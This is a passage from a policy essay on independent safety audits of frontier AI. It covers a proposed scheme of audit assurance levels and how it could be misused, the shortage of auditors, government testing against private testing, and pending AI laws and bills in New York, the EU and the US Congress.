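Suppose a hospital is thinking of buying Larch, a fictional AI model, to answer patients' questions. The sales slide says "independently audited for safety". If the company followed the proposals above, it would have to write something like this:

> From March 1 to March 19, 2027, Fenwick Labs tested whether Larch 4.1 can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Fenwick used the model through our customer interface, with the safety filters on and off, and read documents we supplied. It found no evidence that Larch 4.1 can reliably help with either. This was an AAL-1 (limited assurance) audit, so Fenwick relied on our statements and could not rule out that we had concealed something. It did not examine later versions, the models we use internally, our protection against theft, or the accuracy of medical answers. We chose Fenwick and paid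 it $400,000. The result expires on June 19, 2027, or as soon as we change the model or its filters.

The exclusion of medical accuracy matters most to the hospital because its staff would take "safety" to mean patient safety, which Fenwick did not assess. An unexplained claim of "safety" would be hard to defend under the FTC commissioner's reasoning about "bias" in the IntelliVision case.

The main limits fit on a slide in 30 words, so lack of space is a poor excuse for the original wording. The slide could read: "Larch 4.1, March 2027: a limited audit (AAL-1) found no reliable help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Medical accuracy not tested. We chose and paid the auditor. Expires June 19."

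Few companies would volunteer this while their rivals used the shorter phrase. But buyers could demand it, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments go first. A government would require an audit at a stated level, for stated risks, by an accredited auditor before buying AI for high-stakes work such as health or defense.

### How the proposals could go wrong

Companies could use an assurance level as another marketing badge, even though it measures how sure the auditor is, not how safe the company is. If an auditor concluded at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards were very poor, the company could still truthfully put "AAL-3 audited" on its website.

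The level also does not indicate how strict the criteria were. According to the paper, current laws generally require developers to have some kind of safety policy but set few standards for its contents. An auditor could therefore be highly confident that a company had followed a weak policy. The name may also confuse readers, since "Level 1" sounds like the top of a scale and computer security already uses the initials AAL for something else.

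The paper anticipates some of this, warning that when a measure becomes a target, companies pursue the measure and neglect what it stood for. It calls for keeping the goals of auditing fixed while the methods change, and for independent watchdogs to check whether published claims meet the standards for each AAL. Those checks would help buyers who consult the watchdogs, but would do little for a procurement officer who only has to record whether the vendor has an AAL.

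Accreditation and compulsory audits could also protect large, established firms. The cheapest AAL-1 audit would cost 0.06% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in yearly revenue, but 6% for a startup with $5 million. The authors accept that some small companies might give up on a product rather than pay for an audit. They would let people without accreditation do limited audit work, such as technical analysis, under an accredited lead. They also want many of the oversight body's board members to come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

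The public would still see only part of many audits. The paper proposes giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators, while everyone else gets a summary. Disagreements between the auditor and the company about redactions would go to arbitration. At AAL-3, an oversight body would also read the unredacted report and could inspect the audit. This would improve on METR's recent work on Anthropic's research speed, where readers had to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence. But buyers would still rely on someone else's reading of evidence they cannot see.

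The shortage of auditors may be the hardest problem to fix quickly. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. Many other experts own shares in the companies that need auditing. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, and letting recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical jobs under a lead auditor with no such ties. They think there could soon be enough auditors for broad coverage at the lower levels, but not at the higher ones. If a law required more audits than the field could do well, auditors would have a strong incentive to rush.

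### Government inspectors and unpaid researchers

Developers can't dismiss government inspectors, who don't depend on them for contracts. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a bill before Congress, the SAFE AI Act, that would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. New York is also moving toward public testing. According to *New York will independently test AI models* (Shanklin, 2026), the state's research center will check AI companies' work rather than rely on their claims.

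Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire and retain enough experts and to keep up with new models. They also argue that giving governments the main responsibility for audits would concentrate too much power over AI.

Their own figures weaken the objection about hiring. The UK's AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, while METR had at most about 50 employees and Apollo about 20. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had far fewer resources, so the objection is stronger in the United States. Both government bodies have found safety problems that developers fixed before releasing a model.

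The worry about government power is harder to dismiss, because under the SAFE AI Act the government would set the standards, test the models and decide whether to block a release. If it made a mistake at one stage, no separate institution would be well placed to catch it.

Another advantage of researchers without a contract is that the company can't edit or delay their work. Outsiders exposed the weak results behind TRUSTe's seals and the random scores in one of New York's bias audits. They can also test whether a company notices misuse by ordinary customers, which an auditor with a special account can't do properly. But they don't see internal models or documents, and a company may suspend their accounts for breaking its terms of use. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith and report problems responsibly. Companies could offer much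 of this protection now by promising not to retaliate.

### What laws and bills require

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must register with the state and publish a safety framework. All covered developers must publish reports on their models and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

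None of these duties is an outside audit. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a proposed successor to the law would add independent audits by state-licensed auditors. The current law also exempts incident reports from public records requests. Under the paper's expiry rules, a serious incident should trigger a new review, but a buyer in New York might never learn of the incident.

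Disclosure rules alone leave buyers with nobody independent to confirm what a developer reports, though there is an argument for stopping at disclosure for now. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study by the think tank AEI of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

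The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, but lets the developers do the testing themselves. Companies that sign the accompanying Code of Practice must also get independent external evaluations, including after a model is on the market, if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs and complies is presumed to meet its obligations under the Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote. The exception for companies that cannot find an evaluator is understandable given the shortage of evaluators, but it also gives reluctant companies an excuse to avoid external evaluation.

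Audits against these laws would also differ in the risks they cover. According to the paper, the New York and California laws leave out emotional dependence on AI and similar social harms, which the EU's code partly covers.

Three bills in the US Congress would go further than New York's current law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had passed when Hashim and colleagues compared them on December 4, 2026.

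| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No outside audit among the main duties |
| AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) | Act in force, code voluntary | Independent evaluators for companies that sign the code, if available |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Revised bill | Independent verification organizations, but no binding federal safety standards |
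| MONITOR Act (US) | Introduced December 3 | Independent verification organizations, with government approval needed before release |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, testing against government standards |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act gives more detail on how verification might work, but its sponsor, Rep. Lori Trahan, released a summary of an updated version in November. The July bill would have required the Commerce Department to license and oversee the verifiers, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), published by Trahan's office. It would also have created a public register of large frontier developers and required the Government Accountability Office to report each year on whether auditors remained independent of the AI industry, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. The register would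 list companies, so it would not by itself reveal audits that a company had kept private.

Fathom, an advocacy group with a co-author on the paper by Brundage and colleagues, supports licensed verifiers. It praised the July bill for letting verifiers compete and improve their methods. The government could revoke a verifier's license if its methods failed in practice.

That threat works best when failures come quickly, but the bill is about catastrophes, which may take years to happen. Suppose a lenient verifier approves a model that has a 1% chance each year of causing one. The verifier has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a visible failure (0.99^10), and meanwhile developers would have good reason to choose it over stricter competitors. To find the weakness earlier, a regulator would need to repeat some of the verifier's work, as the paper's "auditor of auditors" would.

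The SAFE AI Act would avoid competition among verifiers by using government staff, but most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force. The exception is that the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. CAISI, which would set the limits on AI development, would also need many more experts than it had when Brundage and colleagues compared it with its British counterpart.
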